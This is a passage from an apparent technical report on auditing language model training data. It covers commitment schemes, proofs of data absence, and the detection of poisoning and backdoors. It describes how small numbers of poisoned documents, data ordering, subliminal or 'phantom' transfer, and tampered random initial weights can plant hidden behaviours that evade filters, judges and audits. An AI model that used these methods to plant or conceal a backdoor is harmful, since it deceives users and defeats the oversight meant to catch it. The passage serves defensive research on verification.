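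The safest approach is to commit to the raw documents, the packed sequences and the programs that turn the documents into the sequences. The model is trained on the packed sequences, but auditors need the raw documents to find out what the cleaning removed. They can rerun the programs on a random sample of documents and compare the results with the committed sequences. This check doesn't work as well for removing duplicates, because whether a page stays in the corpus depends on all the other pages. The specification in the blueprint by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues has a field for how batches follow from the committed dataset, but none for cleaning or tokenization, so a developer would have to cover those steps separately.

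The commitment also has to fix how often the model trains on each text. Developers commonly use some sources more heavily than others, for instance by repeating an encyclopedia three times and using only a third of a web crawl. If the commitment leaves these mixture weights open, a developer can train 10,000 times on one flattering page about its own product. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) shows how to close this gap for fine-tuning. Each entry in the paper's commitment contains the text, its source, its licence and a hash of the preprocessing. The prover counts how many examples it draws from each source and proves, for every pass over the data, that the counts stay within declared quotas. The quotas rely on correct source labels, though, so if the developer labels an advertisement as an encyclopedia article, the proof will count it towards the encyclopedia's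 quota.

Even the order of the data can carry a backdoor. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) describes a way to plant one in an image classifier without adding or altering any training data. The attacker puts a trigger on some training images, computes the gradient they would produce, then searches the clean images for a batch with a similar gradient and trains on that batch instead. The researchers used 80 such batches, but most models had learned the backdoor after three to five. In the most favourable setting, with full access to the model and a conspicuous trigger, the attack worked about as well as adding poisoned images. It may not work as well on a large language model, but it shows that a clean set of documents does not rule out a backdoor if the developer can freely choose their order.

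### Undeclared, unused and absent data

Three properties of a committed corpus are easy to confuse. Let $u(x)$ be the number of times the run trained on a sequence $x$, and let $d(x)$ be the number the developer declared.

- Completeness: everything the run used was in the commitment, so $u(x) = 0$ for every $x$ outside $D$.
- Faithful use: the run used everything in the commitment as declared, so $u(x) = d(x)$ for every $x$ in $D$, in the declared order.
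- Absence: a particular item $x_0$ is not in $D$.

If the developer of the toy corpus trains on all eight documents and secretly adds a ninth, it has used the committed data faithfully, but the commitment is incomplete. If it instead trains on only seven of the eight, it has not used the data faithfully, although the commitment is complete. In both cases, it can truthfully prove that the ninth document is absent from the committed corpus. An auditor can conclude from this proof that the document is absent from the training run only if the commitment is complete.

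Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found that added data is harder to detect than missing data. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, and checked for memorization, because a model's loss on a text usually drops just after it trains on that text. If the developer skips some of the declared text, the loss on that text doesn't show this drop. But when they secretly added 50% more web text, or 5% more data consisting of code, to one part of the run, the test failed to detect it, because an auditor can't test a model on text they don't have. Rerunning that part of the training did reveal the addition. An attacker can also replace some declared text with undeclared text, keeping the total amount the same.

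### Proving absence and overlap

A Merkle tree built in training order works well for showing that a document is present, but showing that one is absent would require opening every entry. One solution is a second tree with the same hashes in sorted order. For the toy corpus, that order is 12, 25, 31, 44, 58, 63, 79, 90. To show that a document with hash 50 is absent, the developer opens the fourth and fifth entries, 44 and 58. A 50 would have to be between them, but they are adjacent. The developer must also prove that the whole list is sorted, since otherwise the 50 could be elsewhere in the list.

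Another design gives every possible hash its own place in the tree. With two-digit hashes there would be 100 places, and the developer would prove that an item with hash 50 is absent by showing that place 50 is empty. *PoT* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) tested proofs of presence and absence on a training set of 50,000 images, using 256-bit hashes. The proof for ten absent images contained 147 hash values and took about a millisecond to check. The proof for ten images that were present contained 2,530 hash values and took 79 milliseconds. These figures fit a tree of this kind, in which a proof of absence can stop at the first empty branch, here after about 15 levels, while the entry for an image in the training set lies about 256 levels down.

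These proofs cover only exact copies. If somebody adds a comma to a poisoned page, its hash changes completely, and the developer can truthfully prove that the original is absent. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) therefore adds a rolling hash, which moves along the text so that a verifier can look up a fragment without having the whole document. Where the corpus is public, researchers can search the text itself. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a search of 8.3 tebibytes of training data for OLMo 2, an open model, to make sure that certain test documents were new to the model. The researchers looked for shared passages of at least 40 words and replaced 156 documents that had one. Shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may have remained.

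Matching shorter passages catches more near-copies but also more coincidences, since many unrelated documents share a five-word phrase. However strict the definition, a model can sometimes reproduce a text that its corpus does not contain, as the title of *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) indicates. Proving that a document is absent from the corpus therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks what it would have learned from that document.

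Sometimes the list of items to look for is secret. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, considers a bank that suspects a company of training on stolen customer records. The bank can't hand the records to an auditor without breaching privacy again, so it publishes a commitment to them before training. The company commits to its training data and proves that it trained on that data. The auditor then learns whether each training example is in the bank's set, without seeing the example or the rest of the set. A security firm could use the same method with a confidential list of known poisoned pages.

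Sharma built the system for linear and logistic regression and tested it on credit card records. Each membership check took 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds, regardless of the number of records. Checking a billion documents would take 20 terabytes and about 52 days on one machine, or much less time on many machines. A more serious problem is that the company commits to its data twice, once for the proof of training and once for the comparison with the bank's records, and the protocol doesn't ensure that both commitments contain the same data. The company could therefore train on the stolen records and submit different ones for comparison. Sharma calls fixing this the highest priority for future work. Any developer that used one tree for training and an unconnected one for proofs of absence would have the same problem.

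### How small an addition can an auditor find?

The blueprint by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues includes a test for completeness. Suppose the run used $a$ times as much data as the developer declared. Only a fraction $1/a$ of the inputs then come from the committed corpus. The auditor picks $Q$ inputs at random from the record of the run, and the developer has to open each one against the Merkle root. A randomly chosen input passes with probability $1/a$, so all $Q$ of them pass with probability $a^{-Q}$, and

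$$P(\text{detect}) = 1 - a^{-Q}$$

To detect the extra data with 99% probability, the auditor needs $Q \ge \ln 100 / \ln a$.

| Undeclared data | $a$ | Openings for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times the declared amount | 10 | 2 |
| As much again | 2 | 7 |
| One tenth as much | 1.1 | 49 |
| 420,000 tokens on top of 260 billion | 1.0000016 | About 2.9 million |

The last row uses the amounts from a pretraining experiment in which Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest about 10 openings to rule out a doubling of the data. An auditor who made 10 openings would find any of the 420,000 poisoned tokens in about one in 62,000 audits. Opening whole sequences wouldn't help much. With 2,048 tokens per sequence, the corpus has about 127 million sequences, and tightly packed poisoned tokens would fill about 205 of them, the same proportion.

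Overlooking about a millionth of the training data hardly matters when verifying limits on computing power. But a backdoor needs so little text that a test designed to catch large amounts of undeclared data will almost certainly miss it.

Liu and Sharma get better results by recording a hash of the data at every step and replaying a random 1% of the updates. In their experiments, on language models with up to 2 billion parameters, this detected added, removed or swapped data with near certainty when the amounts were typical of poisoning. But they spread the changes evenly over the run. If undeclared data affects $k$ updates, the replay misses all of them with probability $0.99^k$. This probability is 99% for a single update and falls below 1% only at 459 updates. A single update on a batch of a million tokens has room for 420,000 undeclared ones. A backdoor from one batch might well fade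 during the rest of training, but an auditor can't rely on that.

An auditor checking only the data can check every batch instead of a sample. If the developer logs a hash of every batch, an auditor who has the hashes of the committed sequences, the rule for forming batches and the training seed can work out what each hash should be and compare it with the log. The tokens in the example take up about a terabyte at four bytes each, which an ordinary server can hash within a few hours, and the auditor never has to see the text. This check shows that the logged batches match the commitment, but not that the chips trained on them, because a developer could log the declared batch and compute the gradient on another. Ruling that out requires a proof of the gradient steps.

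### Why the commitment has to come before the seed

The training seed determines the initial weights and the data order, so a developer that knows the seed can calculate the weights at any point in the run. It can then write a batch whose gradient pushes those weights in a direction of its choice. If it has to commit to the data before it learns the seed, it can't know what the weights will be when the model trains on a given document.

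Choi and colleagues enforce this order by computing the seed from the data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, H(d_n) \,\|\, s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the documents and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a 32-bit number that the developer picks, so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. Changing one letter in one document gives a new seed, which produces new initial weights and a new order for the whole corpus. So if a developer edits a document to suit its place in the run, the edit changes the weights and order it was designed for. The developer can still search through about 4.3 billion seeds by varying $s_{\text{rand}}$, so a seed from public randomness is safer.

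The developer has to finalize the programs and mixture weights at the same time as the text. Otherwise, after learning the seed, it could try thousands of settings for its duplicate filter and keep the one that left the corpus most useful for planting a behaviour. This timing rule only stops poison that depends on appearing at a particular moment in training, not poison that works wherever the shuffle puts it.

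### Data that does not exist before the run

Developers can't always commit to the whole corpus in advance, because some data, such as a new month of news articles, may arrive during training. Choi and colleagues suggest treating each delivery as a separate dataset with its own commitment and seed. Each delivery has to be large enough that the developer can't search through the possible orders of its documents. Eight documents have only 40,320 possible orders, whereas 20 have more than two quintillion.

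Text that the model writes during training is harder to commit to. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model answers a prompt, the program scores the answer, and the score determines the next update. The answer depends on the weights at that moment, so nobody can hash it beforehand. Choi and colleagues' protocol does not cover this case.

The developer can instead commit to the procedure that generates such text. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose adding the random seeds and settings for generating answers to the training specification. Given the committed weights, the prompt and the seed, only one answer is possible, so the developer can prove that the stored answer is the right one. They leave this extension as an open problem and recommend starting with tasks where a fixed rule sets the score, such as whether a program passes its tests. If another model does the scoring, it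 needs a commitment and a proof of its own training, since it could also have a backdoor. An auditor would also have to examine the prompts and the scoring rule as closely as the corpus, since a biased rule can plant behaviour even if no document is poisoned.

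## Auditing the content of the committed data

A developer can commit to a poisoned corpus, train on it honestly, and pass every check on the computation, so only an examination of the data by people or classifiers can support the premise that $D$ contains nothing planted. How thorough that examination must be depends on how much poisoned data it takes to plant a behaviour.

### How little poison is enough

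For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they ran every combination with three seeds.

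Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a choice between 50 equally likely tokens at each position.

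With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with only 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13B model's corpus (420,000 of 260 billion tokens) and 0.0035% of the 600M model's. The effect was similar despite this roughly 20-fold difference, so the attack depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus. A larger corpus therefore gives little protection, and it makes the poison harder to find.

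In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model with public checkpoints from every stage of pretraining, with poison that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed from three points in the original run, and each time about four batches consisting only of poison were enough to implant the backdoor, however much clean text the model had already seen. Clean training afterwards weakened the backdoor slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. It also stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so a tester would be less likely to set off the backdoor by accident. Fine-tuning the model to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

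Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours that would be of little use to a company that wanted its chatbot to favour its own products. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. Hu and colleagues' results with command-line agents suggest that they might. With a rare string as the trigger, one 4B agent issued the attacker's command on 20% of prompts when poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, 0.8% when it made up 0.01%, and 1.4% when it made up 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. These are single runs, so the higher rate at the lowest dose is probably noise. The results are also not directly comparable with those of Souly and colleagues, because Hu and colleagues measured success after a full course of post-training, which may have removed some of the effect. They did not test the lower doses with their stronger trigger, the file path.

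### Sampling and filtering

Suppose the 260 billion tokens are 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 250 of them are poisoned. An auditor who draws $n$ documents at random gets at least one poisoned document with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{250}{260{,}000{,}000}\right)^n$$

For this to reach 99%, $n$ has to be about 4.8 million. At one minute per document, that is 80,000 hours of reading, or about 40 years of full-time work for one person. The auditor also has to recognise the poison, and if they recognise only one poisoned document in ten, they need 48 million draws for the same assurance. A page that ends in 600 random tokens would be easy to notice, but Hu and colleagues' poison included notes on routine software changes, which a tired reader would probably miss.

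Hu and colleagues also tried more conspicuous poison, written as transcripts of a user and an assistant in which the assistant issues the command. It worked much less well. With the file-path trigger, 3.2% of prompts produced the command, compared with 92.7% for the ordinary prose. For this attack at least, an auditor can't assume that effective poison will be easier to spot.

An auditor who recognises a single poisoned document can learn the trigger or the command from it, then search the whole corpus for that string with little compute. A filter that deletes suspicious documents without reporting them has a harder job, because it has to catch most of the poisoned ones. To cut 250 poisoned documents to 100, the number at which poisoning failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments, it has to catch 60%. But a developer planting its own poison can add more, and the filter would then have to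 catch 99% of 10,000 poisoned documents, or 99.9% of 100,000, to get down to 100.

A classifier that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would flag 260,000 clean documents in this corpus. That is too many to investigate one by one, but the developer could delete them all and lose only 0.1% of its text. It can therefore tolerate false alarms and set a very low threshold for flagging documents, though this would not catch poison that the classifier scores as completely ordinary.

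### What to prove about a classifier's verdict

If the corpus is confidential, the developer can run an agreed classifier itself and prove the result. The optional classifier proof in the blueprint by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, which shows that the flagged share is below a threshold, runs the classifier on a random sample of documents. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples. To be 99% sure that the true share is no more than $\varepsilon$ above the share in the sample, the sample size has to satisfy

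$$n \ge \frac{\ln 100}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, this is 2.3 million documents. Such a statement suits a rule like "less than 1% of the corpus is pornography", where a slight excess does little extra harm. It doesn't suit backdoors, because 0.1% of a 260-million-document corpus is 260,000 documents, about a thousand times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to plant one. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ to 250 in 260 million would require a sample of 2.5 trillion documents, nearly 10,000 times the size of the corpus. Other formulas for rare events need far fewer documents, but any random sample needs at least the 4.8 million draws calculated above.

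The statement an auditor needs is that the classifier flags nothing at all:

$$c(d_i) = 0 \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } N$$

Here $c$ is the classifier and $N$ is the number of documents. The developer has to open every document, prove that it ran the classifier correctly on each one, and show that it left none out.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that can audit the content of small committed datasets. The developer first publishes a proof of training. Anyone can then propose an audit function. If the developer agrees to run it, they publish the output with a proof that the audit used the same data and weights. One example is a copyright audit, which compares every training image with a protected one. For a set of 1,020 flower photographs, this audit cost \$108, or about 10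 cents per image. Checking a proof takes milliseconds.

At 10 cents each, 260 million documents would cost \$26 million. A frontier developer could afford that, but the estimate assumes that proving a text classifier costs no more than proving the small image model used here. A large language model would probably recognise more kinds of poison but cost far more to prove. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the fastest existing system takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, the corpus would take 65 million hours of computing. Running the same model without proofs would be far cheaper, so an auditor whom the developer trusts with the text has a large advantage over one who may see only proofs.

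Even a complete scan certifies only the classifier's output. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list data poisoning as one of two major limitations of their system. If the classifier is public, a developer can test its poison beforehand and reword it until it passes. An auditor could reduce this problem by publishing a commitment to a secret classifier and revealing the classifier only after the developer has committed to the corpus. The developer would then delete whatever the classifier flagged and publish a new root before anybody drew the training seed. The auditor could use each classifier only once, because the next developer could study it after it was revealed.

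### Poison that no reader can see

Some poisoned data contains no suspicious content. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite much more often than it had before fine-tuning.

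Their explanation assumes that both models start from the same weights $\theta_0$. Suppose the teacher's weights are $\theta_0 + \delta$, where the small change $\delta$ contains the liking for cats along with everything else that sets the teacher apart. For any input, let $J$ be the matrix that says how the model's output responds to small changes in the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its weights move by about

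$$\Delta\theta = \eta J^\top J \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta \|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Copying the teacher's numbers can therefore transfer some of its preference for cats. If the student starts from different weights, its own matrix replaces $J^\top$ in the first formula, and the step no longer has to point towards the teacher.

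Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights, but later experiments did find it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models that differ in their initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted the students that showed a stronger preference for the target animal than every control student, each of which had learned from a teacher without the preference. They then measured how much the probability of naming the animal had risen in the students they counted.

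| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared initial weights made transfer much stronger but were not necessary for it. The pattern was less clear in a second family, OLMo, where sharing initial weights gave no visible advantage over sharing a corpus. The median rise there was 9.6 points for the same model and between 2.1 and 3.4 points for the other combinations.

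Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Many of the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by fine-tuning a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect is strongest with an intermediate number of additional weights and disappears with full fine-tuning. The effect also depended on the surrounding text. In one setting, a student named wolves about 50% of the time when the test used the same standard instructions as the fine-tuning, but 13% of the time when the testers removed them. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer under full fine-tuning in a Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

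Ordinary sentences can also carry the signal. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) prompted a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase unrelated texts. Student models trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal. This happened even when the texts expressed dislike of the animal.

All these students had already been pretrained, so the results don't apply directly to a model that starts from random weights. A developer who knew those weights in advance could recreate the strongest case by training a teacher from them. Fixing the data before drawing a public seed would prevent this, but the weaker transfer between unrelated models would remain possible.

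The closest evidence for pretraining comes from *Winter Soldier*, by Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025). They wanted to give dataset owners a way to prove that somebody had trained on their data. They used gradients to design poison that taught models a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the corpus. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens and did not lower benchmark scores. Even an auditor who knew both the prompt and the response would not have found them by searching the corpus.

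### Phantom Transfer

A preference for an animal is harmless, and few developers train on lists of random numbers. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to a realistic dataset and a more worrying aim. They had a teacher answer the 52,000 requests in Alpaca, a public set of instructions for fine-tuning. They gave the teacher hidden instructions to write with a positive attitude towards one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The requests also included an instruction to keep answers short, which left little room to express this attitude openly.

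The team then removed answers that revealed the target. It used about 100 search patterns per target to find words such as "Parliament" or "sterling". A language model that had been told about the attack rated each remaining answer three times, and the team discarded the answer if any rating indicated even slight favour towards the target. The surviving answers looked like ordinary brief replies, such as "59°" in response to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

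Students fine-tuned on these answers still picked up the attitude. Unlike in most earlier results, it transferred between unrelated models. With Google's Gemma 3 as the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Reagan in about 80% of answers to questions about its favourite figure, while students trained on clean answers almost never did. The strength of the effect was hard to predict, and for Reagan it ranged from 6% to 96% across three further students.

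Draganov and colleagues tested eleven defences, including a control that deleted a random tenth of the data. Two defences looked for unusual word frequencies, and two used a language model as a judge. In each pair, one version was given no information about the attack, while the other had unrealistic help, such as a clean copy of the dataset to compare against or a full description of the attack. Another defence had a different model paraphrase every answer. Four more converted the texts into lists of numbers and looked for outliers or clusters. The last was a classifier trained on real examples of the poison.

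The word-frequency filters and judges caught every sample of a conventional backdoor with a fixed trigger word. On Phantom Transfer, none caught more than 6% of the poisoned answers, about the rate at which they flagged clean ones. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training on the data that some of the defences let through.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
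|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth deleted | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Every answer paraphrased | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Draganov and colleagues call the effect of the judge and the paraphrasing marginal. That seems too pessimistic for paraphrasing, which cut the figure for Reagan from 78% to 24%. But it did not lower the figure for the United Kingdom, and a defender would not know beforehand whether it would help.

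The team also built a version with a trigger. One model that admired Reagan reworded the requests, and another that favoured Catholicism wrote the answers. Students trained on an even mixture of these examples and clean ones expressed a preference for Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned Reagan. Questions that mentioned the United States also had some effect, so the trigger was not very precise. Swapping the two themes worked much less well.

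The experiments are limited as evidence about pretraining because they all used supervised fine-tuning, and most of the datasets consisted entirely of poison. When the team added clean examples, success depended on the percentage of poison. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite. Dependence on percentage would be good news if it held in pretraining, because someone who sneaks a few hundred pages into a web crawl could not reach such a percentage, although a developer could. Developers increasingly use language models to write or rewrite training text, and whoever controls the model that writes it can affect all of that text. Nobody has shown whether this would plant a preference during pretraining, where the synthetic text is mixed with a great deal of human writing.

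Draganov and colleagues also did not test whether human readers could find patterns that the automated defences missed. The samples looked harmless to the researchers.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

If the meaning of a text gives nothing away, an auditor can look at what the text does to the weights. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour. One common measure for an example $z$ and a behaviour $q$ is

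$$\mathrm{IF}(z, q) = \nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(q)$$

The two gradients show which way the weights would move to make $z$ or $q$ more likely, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. A large positive score means that training on $z$ also makes $q$ more likely. The score refines the product of gradients that Zhan and colleagues used to explain why some backdoors survive clean training. $H$ is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out.

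In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (September 2026), Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested three data attribution methods on lists of numbers generated by teacher models with a favourite animal. They used three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and three animals for each. In one of the best cases, a Qwen model and dogs, training on the 10% of tokens with the highest scores had the same effect as training on the whole dataset. For the same model and elephants, choosing high-scoring or low-scoring tokens made much less difference.

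The results also depended on whether the team removed single tokens or whole examples. EK-FAC, the most accurate method, gave a useful signal for tokens in every setting, though its strength varied. When the team removed whole examples, the scores of all three methods were nearly useless for the OLMo model, except for dogs. The signal seems to come from a few tokens scattered across many examples, so averaging over an example hides it. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for why attribution worked in some settings but not others.

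Even a reliable version would be seriously limited for a content audit, because the auditor has to supply $q$. Weckbecker and colleagues found the examples that make a model like dogs by computing the gradient for answers that name dogs, but an auditor usually doesn't know which planted behaviour to look for. The team also computed the scores with a model that already had the preference, whereas a content audit should ideally finish before training begins. Calculating a gradient for every document also takes about as much computing as training on the corpus once.

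Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found another possible signal. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that produces a certain trait when added while the model is running. The gradients of text from a teacher steered this way correlated with the steering vector. This could become a tool for auditing data, but the auditor would again need some idea of the trait, or a large collection of steering vectors to try.

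### Provenance, public corpora and audits of the model

Because content is a weak guide, several of these researchers recommend looking at where the data came from. Hu and colleagues argue that the provenance of the corpus should count as part of an agent's security. A developer could show that its copy of a web page matches the one in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which would rule out later changes by the developer. An auditor could then concentrate on text without an independent origin, such as documents the developer wrote, bought or generated.

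A genuine web page can still contain poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in a training set. They simulated the attack on archived pages to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, the program that extracts text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the usual filters for language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance of success per page. To get 250 poisoned pages into a corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. Advertisements would not work, because the crawler did not save their text.

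Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favoured one company over a competitor. The poison shifted the models' preferences, but clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, compared with less than 15% in one with 709 million. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models were more vulnerable even after post-training, so the influence of model size may depend on the planted behaviour.

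Provenance is more useful against Phantom Transfer. The teacher's answers looked innocent, but the hidden instructions behind them explicitly required a positive attitude towards the target. If the developer had to commit to the procedure that generated the text, as with text written during training, an auditor could read those instructions. An attacker could instead fine-tune the preference into the teacher's weights, as Tang and colleagues and Weckbecker and colleagues did. The auditor would then have to examine how the developer trained the teacher, and perhaps also the model that wrote the teacher's data.

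The developer could also train on a public corpus, such as FineWeb or Dolma. Anyone could then recompute the Merkle root and examine the text with their own methods, even years after the model's release. If ten auditors each had an independent 80% chance of missing the poison, all ten would miss it only 11% of the time. In practice, they would share many blind spots, as the defences against Phantom Transfer did. The developer would also have less opportunity to plant anything in a corpus that somebody else compiled. However, outsiders can read the public filters and write poison that passes them, and frontier developers have commercial and legal reasons to keep their corpora secret.

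Auditors can also examine the finished model, as Draganov and colleagues did in several ways. Petri, a program in which one language model interrogates another, hardly distinguished the poisoned models from a clean one. Simple direct questions did better. A judge found something odd in every test of a model with a pro-Reagan attitude and no trigger, but also in 30% of the tests of the clean model. Direct questions worked much less well on the models with a trigger. The team suggests comparing a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning, but a model fresh from pretraining has no trusted earlier version to compare with.

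Audits of the model and the data can still help each other. Data attribution requires a suspected behaviour, which investigators may find by testing the model or watching it in use. Suppose users notice two years after release that a chatbot steers certain customers towards its developer's products. If the developer has to keep the committed corpus, investigators can search it for the documents responsible and find out who supplied them.

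## Public randomness for the initial weights and the data order

A developer with a clean corpus and a harmless training program can still plant a backdoor by choosing the random numbers used in pretraining. These numbers determine the initial weights and the order of the data, and sometimes smaller choices such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some simple models, someone who controls only these numbers can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find.

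### A backdoor made from random numbers

Their main construction uses a method called random Fourier features, which trains a network with one hidden layer. The program first draws a random vector $g_i$ and a random offset $b_i$ for each hidden unit. Every entry of $g_i$ comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and these numbers never change afterwards. For an input $x$, the unit computes a feature

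$$\phi_i(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

where $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Training only has to find the weights $w_i$ for adding up the features. The model's answer is the sign of the total, $\sum_i w_i \phi_i(x)$. For a bank's loan model, a positive total could mean approval.

The attacker picks a secret vector $\omega$ as the backdoor key. It then draws each $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, in which $\langle g_i, \omega\rangle$ is always very close to a half-integer, such as $-0.5$ or $1.5$. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds $\omega$ to the input. Shifting a cosine by half a turn reverses its sign, and further whole turns make no difference, so for some integer $k$

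$$\phi_i(x + \omega) \approx \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i) + (2k+1)\pi\big) = -\phi_i(x)$$

For example, let $\omega = (1, 2, 0)$ and $g = (0.3, 0.6, -1.1)$, so $\langle g, \omega\rangle = 1.5$. If $\langle g, x\rangle + b$ is 0.1 for a loan application $x$, the feature is $\cos(0.2\pi)$, or about 0.81. Adding $\omega$ to $x$ changes the feature to $\cos(3.2\pi)$, or about $-0.81$. Every other feature changes sign too, so a total of $-2.3$ becomes 2.3 and the bank approves the loan.

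The attacker does everything else honestly. It uses the bank's data and the prescribed algorithm, and it can find the weights $w_i$ by any standard method, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples. A proof of training that takes the random numbers as given would therefore be valid. The backdoor works on any input unless the model is almost undecided about it.

The change to the input can also be small. In a model that takes 160,000 numbers, the construction allows a key that alters only 400 of them. Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to steal, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get $\omega$, then use it on any application.

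### Why tests of the initial weights are not enough

An auditor who knew $\omega$ could expose the backdoor with a single multiplication. Without it, they would have to find its direction in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The tampered vectors lie in thin parallel layers, so researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". For a key with 400 non-zero entries, the construction gives $\omega$ a length of $2\sqrt{400} = 40$, and the layers are $1/40 = 0.025$ apart. The vectors spread over several units in every direction, so even a histogram along the right direction would look like a normal bell curve unless its bars were narrower than 0.025.

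With enough vectors and unlimited computing power, the auditor could find the layers. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient method for telling these vectors from clean ones would also solve certain problems about lattices, the regular grids of points on which much of modern cryptography relies. If those problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, every efficient test will fail, even if the auditor receives the training data, the finished model and all the random numbers.

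The paper's second construction is for networks with one layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The tampered vectors vary more than they should in a secret direction. The security of this backdoor depends on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random network.

Neither theorem covers a trained transformer. In both constructions, the hidden layer keeps its random values, but pretraining changes all of a transformer's weights over many thousands of steps, which might destroy the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether an undetectable backdoor in the initial weights could survive gradient descent.

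The difficulty of testing does carry over to transformers, because it depends only on the vectors, not on what training later does with them. Transformers also commonly start from normally distributed weights, and an attacker could replace some of these with pancake vectors. If the lattice problems are hard, no efficient test of the initial weights would detect the substitution, whether or not the backdoor worked after training. Pretraining also doesn't erase every trace of the initial weights, since Tang and colleagues found that hidden preferences pass more easily between models that started from the same weights. An auditor therefore has to know where the initial weights came from.

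### Whether the lattice problems are still hard

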